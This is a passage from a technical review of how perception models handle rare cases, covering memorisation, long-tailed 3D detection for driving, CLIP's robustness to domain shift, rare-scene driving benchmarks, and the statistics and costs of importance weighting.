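In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Zhang trained thousands of networks on random subsets of standard image collections. To identify which images the networks memorised, they compared, for each training image, the networks trained on it with those that were not. Removing the memorised images from training reduced accuracy on new images more than removing the same number at random. They also found test images that networks tended to classify correctly only if one particular training image, usually a close lookalike,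 was in the training set.

In practice, mistakes in the data are hard to distinguish from useful rare examples. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on memorisation, notes that networks memorise both, and that measuring how much training on an example changes the model's prediction for it doesn't separate the two. A team that cleans its data by deleting the examples the model predicts poorly will delete some of its most valuable ones. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that memorising can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theory's idealised settings apply to typical datasets.

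Feldman treats each rare kind separately. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised examples can also help in combination. A network that had memorised one example of an overturned lorry and one of a flooded street might do better on an overturned lorry in a flooded street. One-off examples would then be more useful than the calculation above implies.

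### Common and rare classes in 3D detection

In *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection*, Peri, Dave and colleagues (2022) measured how well detectors for driverless cars handle rare classes. They used nuScenes, a driving dataset whose standard benchmark ignores strollers and counts children and adults as one class. They retrained existing detectors on all 18 classes, the most common of which has 1,670 times as many labelled objects as the rarest. The table gives average precision on a 100-point scale.

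| Detector | Sensor | Classes with over 50,000 objects | 5,000 to 50,000 | Under 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | Camera | 39.0 | 23.3 | 2.9 |
| PointPillars | Lidar | 64.2 | 28.4 | 3.4 |
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 76.4 | 43.1 | 3.5 |
| TransFusion | Both | 73.9 | 41.2 | 9.8 |

Later detectors have a similar gap between common and rare classes. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023) reports that CMT, which uses both sensors, scores 79.9 on common classes and 4.8 on rare ones.

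The rows can't be read as scaling curves, because the classes differ in difficulty as well as in number of examples. The rare classes include strollers and children, which are small and return few lidar points, so they would be harder to detect than cars even with equal numbers of examples. Peri and colleagues think even a person couldn't recognise some of these objects from the lidar points alone.

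Peri and colleagues then changed CenterPoint in three steps. The original network has separate sets of layers for different groups of classes, and these overfit when a group has few examples. They first replaced these with layers that all classes share, leaving one small layer specific to each class. Next, they trained the network to give each object broader labels as well as its own, so that a child is also a "pedestrian" and an "object". Finally, they ran a separate camera detector and discarded any lidar detection that had no camera detection nearby.

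| Version of CenterPoint | Car | Construction worker | Stroller | Child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.4 | 14.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Shared layers | 88.1 | 22.2 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| Shared layers and broader labels | 88.6 | 25.3 | 8.7 | 0.1 |
| The same, filtered by camera | 88.5 | 35.8 | 31.6 | 5.3 |

Sharing features recovered 11 points for construction workers and almost 9 for strollers without any new examples, and it also improved results for cars. It did not help with children. In terms of the formula, sharing features lets examples of other classes do more to reduce error on the rare ones. For strollers, nearly three-quarters of the improvement came from the camera, which supplied information missing from the input.

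Much of the remaining error on children comes from confusion with other pedestrians. The final score for children rises from 5.3 to 15.2 if the scoring ignores cases where the detector labels another kind of pedestrian "child". For a car that has to brake, mislabeling a pedestrian this way is less serious than missing a child.

More examples also help. Ma and colleagues trained the camera detector separately, so it could learn from external image collections that have no matching lidar data and contain more objects from rare classes. Their complete system raised average precision on the six rarest classes from 12.8 to 20.0. In the doctoral thesis *Towards Scalable Open-World 3D Perception*, which includes this work, Peri (2026) attributes a 4.2-point gain on rare classes to the external data.

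### Whether the best training mix is the deployment mix

It seems natural to match the training mix to deployment, but under Rolf's formula this is usually not optimal. For a training set of fixed size, the best mix is the one where an additional example would reduce deployment error by the same amount whichever group it came from. If all groups have the same exponent p, this gives

best share of group g ∝ (γ_g × σ_g²)^(1/(p+1))

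where γ_g is the group's share of deployment and σ_g² is the constant in its own-count term. The power is less than 1, which compresses the differences between groups. With p = 0.5 and equal constants, a group that makes up 1% of deployment should get about 4.5% of the training set. The first examples of a group reduce its error the most, and this partly makes up for its small weight in the total.

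Suppose that in the running example of slow and fast scenes, each group's error depends only on its own count, with p = 0.5, and that the training set stays the same size. The formula then gives these errors for three mixes.

| Share of fast scenes in training | Slow error | Fast error | Deployment error (40% fast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (original) | 2.0% | 30.0% | 13.2% |
| 40% (same as deployment) | 2.5% | 10.6% | 5.8% |
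| 63.5% (best under the formula) | 3.2% | 8.4% | 5.3% |

The best mix has a much higher share of fast scenes than deployment does, because they are harder to learn. But matching deployment achieves 94% of the possible improvement. If blur keeps the fast-scene error from falling below 10 points, the best share of fast scenes drops to 57%.

Rolf and colleagues found a similarly flat optimum when they varied the mix of groups in a training set of fixed size, repeating each run ten times. Overall error barely changed across the middle of the range, though error on individual groups could change a lot. On CIFAR-4, overall error rose sharply only when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training set. A team can therefore often give its worst group a larger share of the training set without raising overall error much.

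Estimating the best mix from a small sample is less reliable. Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to 2,500 Goodreads reviews from each of two genres and used it to choose a mix that would minimise error on whichever genre did worse. The chosen mixes gave a lower error for the worse genre than equal shares or population shares did. But when they planned a new set eight times the size of the sample, the recommended share for one genre ranged from nearly 0 to 82% across ten random samples.

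The formula also assumes that groups affect each other only through the total number of training examples. That assumption failed in the optical-flow grid, where training on ordinary motion gave the lowest error on doubled motion.

*Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (Pérez-Guijarro, 2025) shows theoretically that a training distribution that differs from the test distribution can be better than a matching one, even when each training distribution is paired with its best efficient learner. Earlier work had shown that a mismatch can help a particular learning method, but that method might have been a poor choice.

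His proof concerns functions that take a string of n bits and return 0 or 1. Each function is determined by a secret key, also n bits long. On almost all inputs, the answers look random to anyone without the key, so an efficient learner trained on random inputs can only guess on new ones. But on n special inputs, each answer gives one bit of the key. If n is 100, there are 2^100 possible inputs, and a random sample would practically never include any of the 100 special ones. A learner trained only on the special inputs gets the whole key and can compute the right answer for any input.

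The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most cryptographers believe they exist, but nobody has proved it. The proof also requires the learner to run in polynomial time, because a learner with unlimited computing time could work out these functions from a moderate number of random examples. Pérez-Guijarro says the construction relies on some examples being much more informative than others, and leaves open whether more natural problems behave this way. For perception, the result removes a general argument for matching but doesn't show which mix to choose.

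### When data from another source does harm

Under the formula, adding data never increases a group's error, because both counts can only grow. Rolf and colleagues found a counterexample in ISIC, which combines images from several studies. They trained one model on all 16,965 training images and another without the 7,401 (44%) that came from a single study, SONIC, and were all benign. They then tested both models on images from the other studies, measuring AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random malignant image above a random benign one. Removing SONIC raised AUROC from 0.890 to 0.905.

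Rolf and colleagues suggest that differences in the share of malignant images may be part of the reason. A network can also lower its training error by recognising the style of SONIC's photographs and answering "benign", which does not help it classify images from other studies. Their test, which retrains the network with one source left out at a time, takes a lot of compute for a large model but would reveal this kind of harm.

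Peri found that the effect of pooling driving datasets recorded with different lidar sensors depends on the task. He trained a network on the pooled data to estimate scene flow, the three-dimensional motion of each lidar point between scans. Pooling improved the motion estimates on a dataset the network had never seen. When he added the task of naming each point's class, pooling made the class labels less accurate on unseen datasets. Peri attributes this difference to the fact that people define the classes, whereas motion is a property of the physical world. This is consistent with the annotation differences described earlier.

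In the same experiments, having enough examples of fast objects mattered more than having the right sensor. Of the networks trained on a single dataset, the one trained on TruckScenes, which was recorded mostly on highways from a truck, was the most accurate on fast objects in every dataset, including those recorded in cities from ordinary cars. Peri attributes this to TruckScenes containing the most fast objects.

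### Mobileye's argument about the tail

Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, is more pessimistic about collecting data. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, an opinion piece on the company's website, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue that common examples can drown out what a network learns from rare ones. The piece presents the company's position and ends with a link to its own approach to the problem.

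They consider a network that updates its weights after each example, and a rare case that makes up a fraction f of the data. After T updates, the useful changes for the rare case add up to about f × T. Meanwhile, the common examples also push on the same weights. In their model, a common example has two acceptable answers, and the training data show one of them at random, as when a driver could equally well have gone left or right. These pushes cancel on average but still leave a random drift of about √(T/d), where d is the number of dimensions of the input. The rare case becomes learnable when the useful part exceeds the drift, which requires

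T ≳ 1 / (d × f²)

A case ten times rarer therefore needs a hundred times as many updates, and the network has to be shown it ten times as many times in total. In Feldman's account, by contrast, one example can be enough.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua then assume that the frequencies of rare cases follow a Zipf distribution, in which the case ranked r has a frequency proportional to r^(−β). The share of cases the network has not yet learned falls with the amount of data, T, as T^(−(β−1)/(2β)). Halving this share takes 16 times as much data if β = 2 and 1,024 times as much if β = 1.25.

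The derivation assumes a network with one hidden layer and plain gradient updates, and 90% of its examples are labeled by a coin flip. That is closer to imitating human drivers than to perception, because a car in plain view has only one correct class. Less ambiguity in the common cases means less drift, so the penalty for rarity should shrink. The authors conjecture that deep networks do worse than their model, but report no experiment to test this. Common training techniques, such as reducing the update size over time, also limit the drift.

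Their empirical support is weak too. They cite the "Chinchilla law" for language models as having an exponent below 0.1, and calculate that reducing error a hundredfold would take 10^20 times as much data. But Hoffmann and colleagues, who published that law in 2022, fitted an exponent of about 0.28 for data, and it applies only to the part of the loss above a floor. With 0.28, reducing that part a hundredfold would take about 14 million times as much data. This is far less but still impractical, and neither exponent describes rare road scenes.

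Peri's scene-flow experiments provide independent evidence from perception. Error on moving objects fell as he added training data, both on the datasets he trained on and on TruckScenes when he left it out of training. Artificially varying the training examples made a much larger difference on TruckScenes than on the other datasets. However, he measured error over all moving objects, so his results don't show whether Mobileye's claim about the rarest ones is true.

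Even if Mobileye's formula is right, it is an argument only against collecting more data with the same mix of cases. By that formula, doubling a rare case's share of the training data would cut the number of updates needed to learn it to a quarter.

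## Does pretraining on very large datasets remove the problem?

Collecting enough examples of every rare case is expensive, so many teams start with a pretrained network, one already trained on a far larger and more varied collection of images. They then either use it as it is or fine-tune it by training it further on their own labelled scenes.

Pretraining on a very large dataset should help because it supplies more examples of rare objects. Suppose an object appears in one web image in 100,000. A random sample of 1.2 million web images (the size of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs) would contain about 12 pictures of it, and a sample of 400 million would contain about 4,000. Web images also include sketches, night scenes and odd camera angles, so a large collection should satisfy the overlap condition for many more kinds of input.

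### Pretraining with and without captions

Labeling 400 million images by hand is impractical, so pretraining at this scale uses training targets that don't require hand labels. SimCLR, which uses only images, makes two altered copies of each image. It trains the network to turn the two copies into similar lists of numbers and to turn different images into dissimilar lists.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was trained on images from the web and their captions. One network turns each image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each caption. Training brings an image's numbers closer to those of its own caption and moves them further from those of other images' captions. To classify a new image, the user writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a stroller" and "a photo of a wheelchair", and picks the class whose phrase has the numbers closest to the image's. This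 is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes.

### CLIP on shifted versions of ImageNet

By 2021, researchers had built several test sets with the same classes as ImageNet but different kinds of image. ImageNet-Sketch has black-and-white drawings, ImageNet-R has paintings and other renditions, and ObjectNet has household objects at odd angles against random backgrounds. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) used seven such sets in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the paper that introduced CLIP. A standard network trained on ImageNet made five times as many mistakes on them as on ImageNet's own test images. Zero-shot CLIP models narrowed the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on these sets by up to 75%.

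Much of this advantage disappeared when they adapted CLIP to ImageNet by fitting a simple classifier to its unchanged image features, using ImageNet's labelled training images. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly, with losses of 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 3.8 on ObjectNet. A team that fine-tunes a pretrained model on data that is 95% slow scenes could similarly see better scores on its own held-out data and no improvement on fast scenes.

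CLIP also failed on some very easy inputs. It classified only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a classic test set, correctly, while a basic statistical model using the raw pixels did better. Radford and colleagues searched the 400 million training images and found almost none that looked like MNIST digits. They concluded that CLIP did little to fix the underlying weakness of deep learning, and called it naive to assume that a huge training set would make all data "effectively in-distribution". They also report that CLIP could do little better than guessing at how far away the nearest car was, which web captions rarely mention.

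### Which part of the recipe helped

CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of its robustness: the size of the training set, its mix of images, the captions used in training, the phrases used in testing, and the training objective, which matches images with their captions. They measured effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on a shifted test set exceeds that of ImageNet-trained models with the same accuracy on the unshifted test set.

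To isolate the effect of captions, Fang et al. (2022) recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network on the images and text, as in CLIP, and another on the same images with class labels. The two were about equally robust, and both were much less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. These were weak networks (the one trained on full captions reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet), so the result is indirect evidence about strong ones.

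In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues used data that did produce robustness, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images called YFCC-15M. They pretrained a network on the images alone with SimCLR, then fine-tuned it on the 11% of images whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, using that name as the label. The network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, while CLIP trained on the same collection scored 37.9% and 19.9%. Captions had made the collection easy to assemble, but training on them directly added little robustness.

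Changing the test phrases or the training objective made little difference either. Earlier work had already ruled out size, because training on a random subset of a dataset, which has the same mix of images, lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness about the same. That left the mix of images as the remaining explanation. Fang and colleagues attribute the gain to greater diversity, but their experiments don't show whether it came from diversity in general or from web images that resembled those in the tests.

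### Removing the lookalikes

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested that possibility in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They used LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and removed near-duplicates to leave 200 million. CLIP classified 35% of test sketches correctly when LAION contained nothing much like them, and up to 69% when it contained a copy.

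They then added ImageNet's training images to LAION and, for each test image, removed every training image more similar to it than the closest one in ImageNet. After this, LAION was no closer to the test set than ImageNet was. They trained CLIP from scratch on each reduced collection and measured these accuracies, in percent:

| Training images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
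| None (of 201 million) | 68.66 | 50.21 | 72.90 |
| 8.3 million similar to ImageNet-Sketch | 68.34 | 44.78 | 69.35 |
| 5.7 million similar to ImageNet-R | 68.71 | 46.92 | 69.48 |
| 12.4 million similar to any of six test sets | 68.05 | 44.12 | 67.88 |

A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy as CLIP on ordinary images, should get about 14% on the sketches. CLIP's original advantage was therefore about 36 points, and removing the lookalikes reduced it by only about 5.

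This result was less encouraging for rare cases than it looked, because the procedure had left many other sketches in the training set. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, it removed similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of cats and chairs. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) returned to the question in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. By a strict threshold, at least 6.4% of the reduced collection from 2023, or about 12 million images, were renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training set.

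They then trained CLIP on 57 million images that the classifier had labelled natural. This model did noticeably worse on renditions than models trained on the mixed collection. They conclude that much of CLIP's success came from training on images in the test style, and that web-scale data gives only an illusion of generalising to new domains. "Illusion" seems a little strong, since they also found that training on one style helps somewhat with the other.

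Together, the two experiments suggest that CLIP needs some examples of a style and some of an object, but not many of that object in that style. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) supports a version of this for pairs of objects, showing that CLIP's accuracy on images that combine two objects could be predicted from how often each one occurred separately in the training data. A driving model might cope with a horse on a motorway at night if it had seen enough horses and enough motorways at night. If horses were rare in its training data, the model would perform worse on the combination too.

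### Counting how often a concept occurs

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied how the number of training examples of a concept is related to a model's performance on it. They took 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, from 27 test datasets and searched for them in five pretraining collections of 3 million to 400 million images. They counted an image only if its caption contained the concept and an image-tagging model also found it in the picture. They then compared the counts with the accuracy of ten CLIP models, and did a similar analysis for 24 models that generate images.

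On average, zero-shot accuracy rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy on a concept ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of examples)

Suppose, for illustration, that b is 10 points and a concept with 100 examples has 40% accuracy. It would then need 1,000 examples to reach 50%, 10,000 to reach 60% and 100,000 to reach 70%. The line can't continue forever, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Over a limited range, it looks much like the previous section's group scaling laws with a small exponent.

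More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare in each collection, and they were largely the same concepts. The correlations between the collections' concept counts ranged from 0.63 to 0.97, although their makers had gathered and filtered them differently. Another general web collection would therefore mostly add more of what the first one had.

Udandarao and colleagues also built a test set, "Let It Wag!", from 290 of the rarest concepts, including wormsnakes and eggnog. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, but the gap was smaller for larger models. Among the larger models, each extra point on ImageNet corresponded to about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts.

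Concepts, like the detector classes in the previous section, differ in difficulty as well as frequency, so the line doesn't show how much accuracy on wormsnakes would improve if someone added 10,000 pictures of them. Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test sets, which lowered accuracy, but the trend remained. They also found the trend in models trained on 30 million synthetic images with a different mix of concepts. The synthetic check partly addresses the difference in difficulty, because the common concepts in that set need not be the easy ones. But neither check varied the count of one concept while holding everything else fixed. The published lines also average over many concepts at each count, so they are a poor guide to any single concept.

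A model can also fail a zero-shot test for reasons unrelated to vision. In 5% to 36% of the image-caption pairs, depending on the collection, the image and caption shared no concept. A model could therefore have been trained on thousands of images of street sweepers and still not connect them to the words "street sweeper".

*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) reports results for much larger datasets. The table shows those for the largest model, which processed 100 billion examples, counting repeats, in every row. It therefore saw the same examples more often when the dataset was smaller.

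| Size of collection | ImageNet, zero-shot | COCO, finding the caption for an image | Dollar Street, location from 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 70.4 | 51.4 | 35.4 |
| 10 billion | 74.4 | 58.0 | 40.9 |
| 100 billion | 75.1 | 57.5 | 46.3 |

Increasing the dataset from 10 billion to 100 billion examples barely changed the results on the two standard tests but added 5.4 points on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from homes around the world. This fits the idea that extra web data mainly helps with things that were scarce in the smaller dataset. It is only weak support, though, because recognising where a photograph was taken is a different task from recognising a rare object.

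### A name or a few labelled examples

A team that meets a new kind of vehicle can give a pretrained model its name, a few labelled pictures of it, or both. With CLIP, a few labelled pictures worked surprisingly badly. Radford and colleagues found that a simple classifier fitted to CLIP's features needed about 16 labelled images per class to match the accuracy CLIP achieved on ImageNet from class names alone (zero-shot).

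CLIP was worse than people at learning from one picture. Five people sorted photographs of cats and dogs into 37 breeds and got 54% right without examples. One example of each breed raised this to 76%, and almost all of the improvement was on images where they had been unsure. CLIP scored 93.5% without examples, but for a rare object that has no common name, or whose name seldom appears in captions, its weakness at learning from one picture matters more than that high score. CLIP's few-shot classifier was about the simplest possible, and better ways of combining a name with a few examples may need less data.

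When labels are plentiful, broad pretraining can preserve distinctions that pretraining on a narrower dataset loses. On German traffic signs, a classifier fitted to CLIP's features beat one fitted to the best ImageNet network's features by 14.7 points. Radford and colleagues suggest this is partly because ImageNet has a single label for all street signs, which may lead a network to ignore the differences between them.

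### Waymo's collection of rare driving scenes

Current driving models often build on networks pretrained on web images and text. Two recent datasets test these models on unusual scenes, but both score the path the model plans. A low score can therefore mean that the model failed to recognise something, or that it recognised it but planned a bad path.

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Waymo's dataset of 4,021 segments, each 20 seconds long, with video from eight cameras. Waymo found the segments using searches by a multimodal language model and hand-written rules for detecting situations such as a cyclist losing control, debris on the road or an emergency vehicle blocking a lane. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of driving logs, the automatic search kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers accepted about 30% of those, which gives the paper's figure of 0.03%.

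That figure is the share of driving that contains any of these situations, so a particular one, such as an animal on a flooded road, is much rarer. The rules also relied on labels from Waymo's detection and tracking software. An object the software missed could not trigger a rule, so the dataset may under-represent the worst perception failures. Scenes chosen by hand and searches for particular objects may have recovered some of them.

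For scoring, human raters choose three possible paths for the next five seconds and give each a mark from 0 to 10. They deduct two points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. At least one of the three paths has to be acceptable. The model's path gets the full mark of a rated path if it stays close enough to it at three and five seconds. At speeds above 11 metres per second, "close enough" at three seconds means within 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise. Outside that box, the mark shrinks by

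0.1^(r − 1)

where r is the larger of the two distances, each divided by its limit. A path 1.2 metres to the side of one marked 10 would get 10 × 0.1^0.2 = 6.3 at that moment. The final score uses the best match, averages the two moments and can't go below 4.

The highest score among the entries described in the paper is 7.99, by Poutine, which builds on a pretrained vision-language model. Swin-Trajectory, a lightweight network without a language model, scored 7.54. The difference is less than half a point on a scale that effectively runs from 4 to 10, and some of it is probably because Poutine's developers used the benchmark's own score as the reward in training. AutoVLA, which also builds on a vision-language model, scored 7.56, only 0.02 more than Swin-Trajectory.

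Training on the rare scenes helped only a little. When Xu and colleagues tested a model based on Google's Gemini, fine-tuning it on the dataset's training segments raised its score from 7.14 to 7.22. Using all the cameras raised the score to 7.30, and sampling several paths before choosing one raised it to 7.39.

### KITScenes LongTail

Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) introduced a second dataset, KITScenes LongTail, in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*. It contains 1,000 scenarios recorded over two years with six cameras. They selected scenes with road closures, accidents, construction, darkness, bad weather or overtaking at over 100 km/h. They did not estimate how often each type occurs, and darkness is not rare. In all of the scenes, the driver has to do something other than follow the lane.

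*Creating Impactful Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2026) explains that the usual measure, distance from a human expert's path, is inadequate here because several manoeuvres may be valid. KITScenes instead compares the model's path with reference paths of different quality. A path like the expert's scores 10 points, one at the wrong speed 7, a reasonable one that ignores the navigation instruction 4, leaving the road 1 and crashing 0. Jerky or winding driving lowers the score by up to two points in the top three categories. On simulated scenes, this score correlated at 0.59 with full simulation results, which makes it useful but far from exact.

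No model had any training on the dataset before these tests.

| Model | Type | Score | Average distance from expert's path (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 | Driving, with reasoning | 5.06 | 2.51 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | Robotics, with reasoning | 4.40 | 3.85 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | General-purpose | 4.18 | 4.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | General-purpose | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | General-purpose | 3.57 | 8.36 |
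| DMAD | Driving, without reasoning | 3.52 | 10.04 |
| AutoVLA | Driving, with reasoning | 3.13 | 22.12 |

The general-purpose models beat DMAD, a system built specifically for driving, which is some evidence for broad pretraining. Gemini Flash and Claude Haiku are their makers' smaller, faster models, so larger ones may do better. But the best score is only about half the maximum, and a typical score near 4 corresponds to a safe path that ignores the instruction. Wagner and colleagues conclude that models that write out their reasoning generalise better to these scenes. AutoVLA is an exception, since it scored below both of the conventional driving systems they tested.

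Some of the lost points clearly have nothing to do with perception. A model might output a written plan to slow down and steer left because its lane is closed ahead, then output a path that continues straight at the same speed. Wagner and colleagues found at least one mismatch between the planned actions and the path in 50% to 97% of scenarios, depending on the model. When they converted the planned actions directly into a path, eight of the ten models scored higher. The two exceptions were Alpamayo 2 and its predecessor, whose original paths were better than their written plans.

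Wagner and colleagues argue that decisions in unusual situations, rather than perception, have long been the main obstacle to self-driving. The low average precision on strollers and children in the previous section gives reason to doubt that perception of rare objects is solved. The two driving benchmarks cannot settle this because they do not score whether the model recognised the unusual object before it chose a path.

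## How does importance weighting correct for a shift, and what does it cost?

A team that fine-tunes a pretrained model has to use the labelled scenes it has, and 95% of them may still be slow. Importance weighting is the standard statistical correction for this mismatch. It needs no new labels because it only changes how much each existing example counts.

### The weighting identity

Let p(x) be the probability of an input x in training and q(x) its probability in deployment. Let ℓ(x) be a model's expected loss on that input. A loss is a penalty for mistakes, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Under covariate shift the right answers stay the same, so ℓ(x) is the same in both settings. The expected loss in deployment is then

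Σ q(x) × ℓ(x) = Σ p(x) × [q(x) / p(x)] × ℓ(x)

where both sums run over all possible inputs. The right-hand side is the average of w(x) × ℓ(x) over the training distribution, and w(x) = q(x) / p(x) is the importance weight. The only algebra is multiplying and dividing by p(x), which fails if p(x) is zero for an input that occurs in deployment. The identity therefore requires overlap.

In the running example, slow scenes make up 60% of deployment and 95% of training, so their weight is 0.60 / 0.95 = 0.63. The weight for fast scenes is 0.40 / 0.05 = 8. The weighted error on the training mix is 0.95 × 0.63 × 2% + 0.05 × 8 × 30% = 1.2% + 12% = 13.2%, which equals the deployment error. The same weights can correct an average over labelled test scenes. To use them in training, the developer multiplies the loss on each scene by its weight, so a mistake on a fast scene adds nearly 13 times as much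 to the training loss as the same mistake on a slow scene.

### Effective sample size

The correction makes the result depend heavily on a few examples. If the loss on every example has the same random variance σ², a weighted average has variance σ² × Σw² / (Σw)², while a plain average of n examples has variance σ² / n. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

For 1,000 training scenes, of which 950 are slow and 50 fast, the steps are:

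- Σw = 950 × 0.632 + 50 × 8 = 600 + 400 = 1,000
- Σw² = 950 × 0.399 + 50 × 64 = 379 + 3,200 = 3,579
- n_eff = 1,000² / 3,579 ≈ 279

Even 279 is too high here, because the formula assumes equal variance, but the model's errors are much less predictable on fast scenes than on slow ones. The 1,000 weighted scenes estimate the deployment error only about as precisely as 120 scenes drawn from deployment would.

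The loss of precision grows quickly as fast scenes become rarer in training. The deployment mix in this table is always 40% fast.

| Share of fast scenes in training | Weight on slow scenes | Weight on fast scenes | Effective size of 1,000 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.00 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 0.75 | 2 | 800 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 8 | 279 |
| 1% | 0.61 | 40 | 61 |
| 0.1% | 0.60 | 400 | 6 |

In the last row, a random set of 1,000 scenes has a 37% chance of containing no fast scenes. Every scene would then have the same weight, and the formula would give an effective size of 1,000. The effective sample size therefore can't show that a kind of case is missing. If the weights are accurate, checking their average can reveal the problem, because it should be close to 1 and here it would be 0.6.

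If the training data cannot contain fast scenes, there is no overlap, and no choice of weights helps. The weighted error would be 0.60 × 2% = 1.2%, which leaves out the 12 percentage points from fast scenes.

### A bound on the price

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, worked out how far the weighted average can be from the truth. Take a loss between 0 and 1 and a model chosen before seeing the n examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

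deployment loss ≤ weighted training loss + 2M × ln(1/δ) / (3n) + √(2D × ln(1/δ) / n)

where M is the largest weight and D is the average squared weight over the training distribution. In the running example M is 8 and D is 3.58. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the two extra terms add up to 16.2 percentage points. With 1,000 examples from deployment itself, M and D would both be 1 and the margin would be 7.9 points. To get the margin back to 7.9 points with weights, the developer would need about 3,800 examples from the training mix.

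The effective sample size also appears in the bound, as n / D, which is 279 here. The bound is loose because it has to hold for any loss between 0 and 1, so it is better for comparing situations than for certifying a system. But a tighter proof couldn't remove all of the error. Cortes and colleagues also show that if the candidate models include one that is always wrong, there is a fixed positive probability that the weighted average misjudges some candidate by at least √((D − 1) / (4n)), which is 2.5 points here.

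Importance weights often have no upper bound. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012), a post on the blog Three-Toed Sloth, describes two bell curves with the same spread and means of 0 and 0.05. The curves are almost identical, yet the weight grows without limit as x increases. This does little harm because the huge weights fall on values that almost never occur. The average squared weight is only 1.0025, so 1,000 examples keep an effective size of about 997. Cortes and colleagues prove a somewhat weaker bound that requires only that the average squared weight be finite.

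The variance of the importance weights can become infinite when training inputs are less spread out than deployment inputs. For Gaussian inputs, it is finite only if the training standard deviation is more than about 71% of the deployment standard deviation. Cortes and colleagues tested ratios above and below this limit on a two-dimensional classification problem, using exact weights. At 75%, learning succeeded. At 30%, the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 examples, because a handful of extreme points had nearly all the weight, even though every input had some chance of appearing in training. Many rare cases in perception are probably closer to the 30% case, where they can appear in the training data but do so too rarely for reweighting to help much.

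### Fitting a straight line to a curve

Weighting is worth its drawbacks only if it changes which model training would choose. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that this depends on whether the model class can represent the true relationship between inputs and outputs. The density ratio q(x) / p(x) is the best weight in large samples when the class can't represent that relationship, but equal weights are best when it can.

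Suppose a model has to predict a car's braking distance, which grows with the square of its speed. The speed can be 0, 1 or 2, and the correct distances are 0, 1 and 4. Half of the slow scenes have speed 0 and half have speed 1, while all fast scenes have speed 2. The model can only be a straight line, fitted by minimising the average squared error.

| | Right answer | Unweighted line | Weighted line |
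|---|---|---|---|
| Speed 0 | 0 | −0.14 | −0.35 |
| Speed 1 | 1 | 1.28 | 1.70 |
| Speed 2 | 4 | 2.69 | 3.74 |
| Mean squared error, training mix | | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Mean squared error, deployment mix | | 0.72 | 0.21 |

No line passes through all three points, so any line has some error. The unweighted line fits the fast scenes poorly because there are few of them. The weighted line fits fast scenes much better and slow ones worse, and its deployment error is 71% lower.

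A parabola would pass through all three points whatever the weights. Tian (2024) gives the general reason in *Lecture 3*, a set of university slides. If the model class contains the true model, the true parameters minimise the expected loss at every input, so they also minimise any average over inputs.

If braking distance really did grow in a straight line with speed and every measurement had equal random error, weights could only add noise. Both fits would be right on average, but the weighted line's random error, measured as mean squared error in deployment, would be about twice the unweighted line's, because weighting discards much of the information about the slope in the 950 slow scenes.

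### Flexible models

Modern perception models are far more flexible than a straight line, and this flexibility might remove the need for weights. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) examines this possibility for kernel ridge regression, which predicts from an input's similarity to the training examples, with a penalty that favours smooth functions. Depending on the measure of similarity, the method can be as rigid as a straight line or flexible enough to follow almost any curve.

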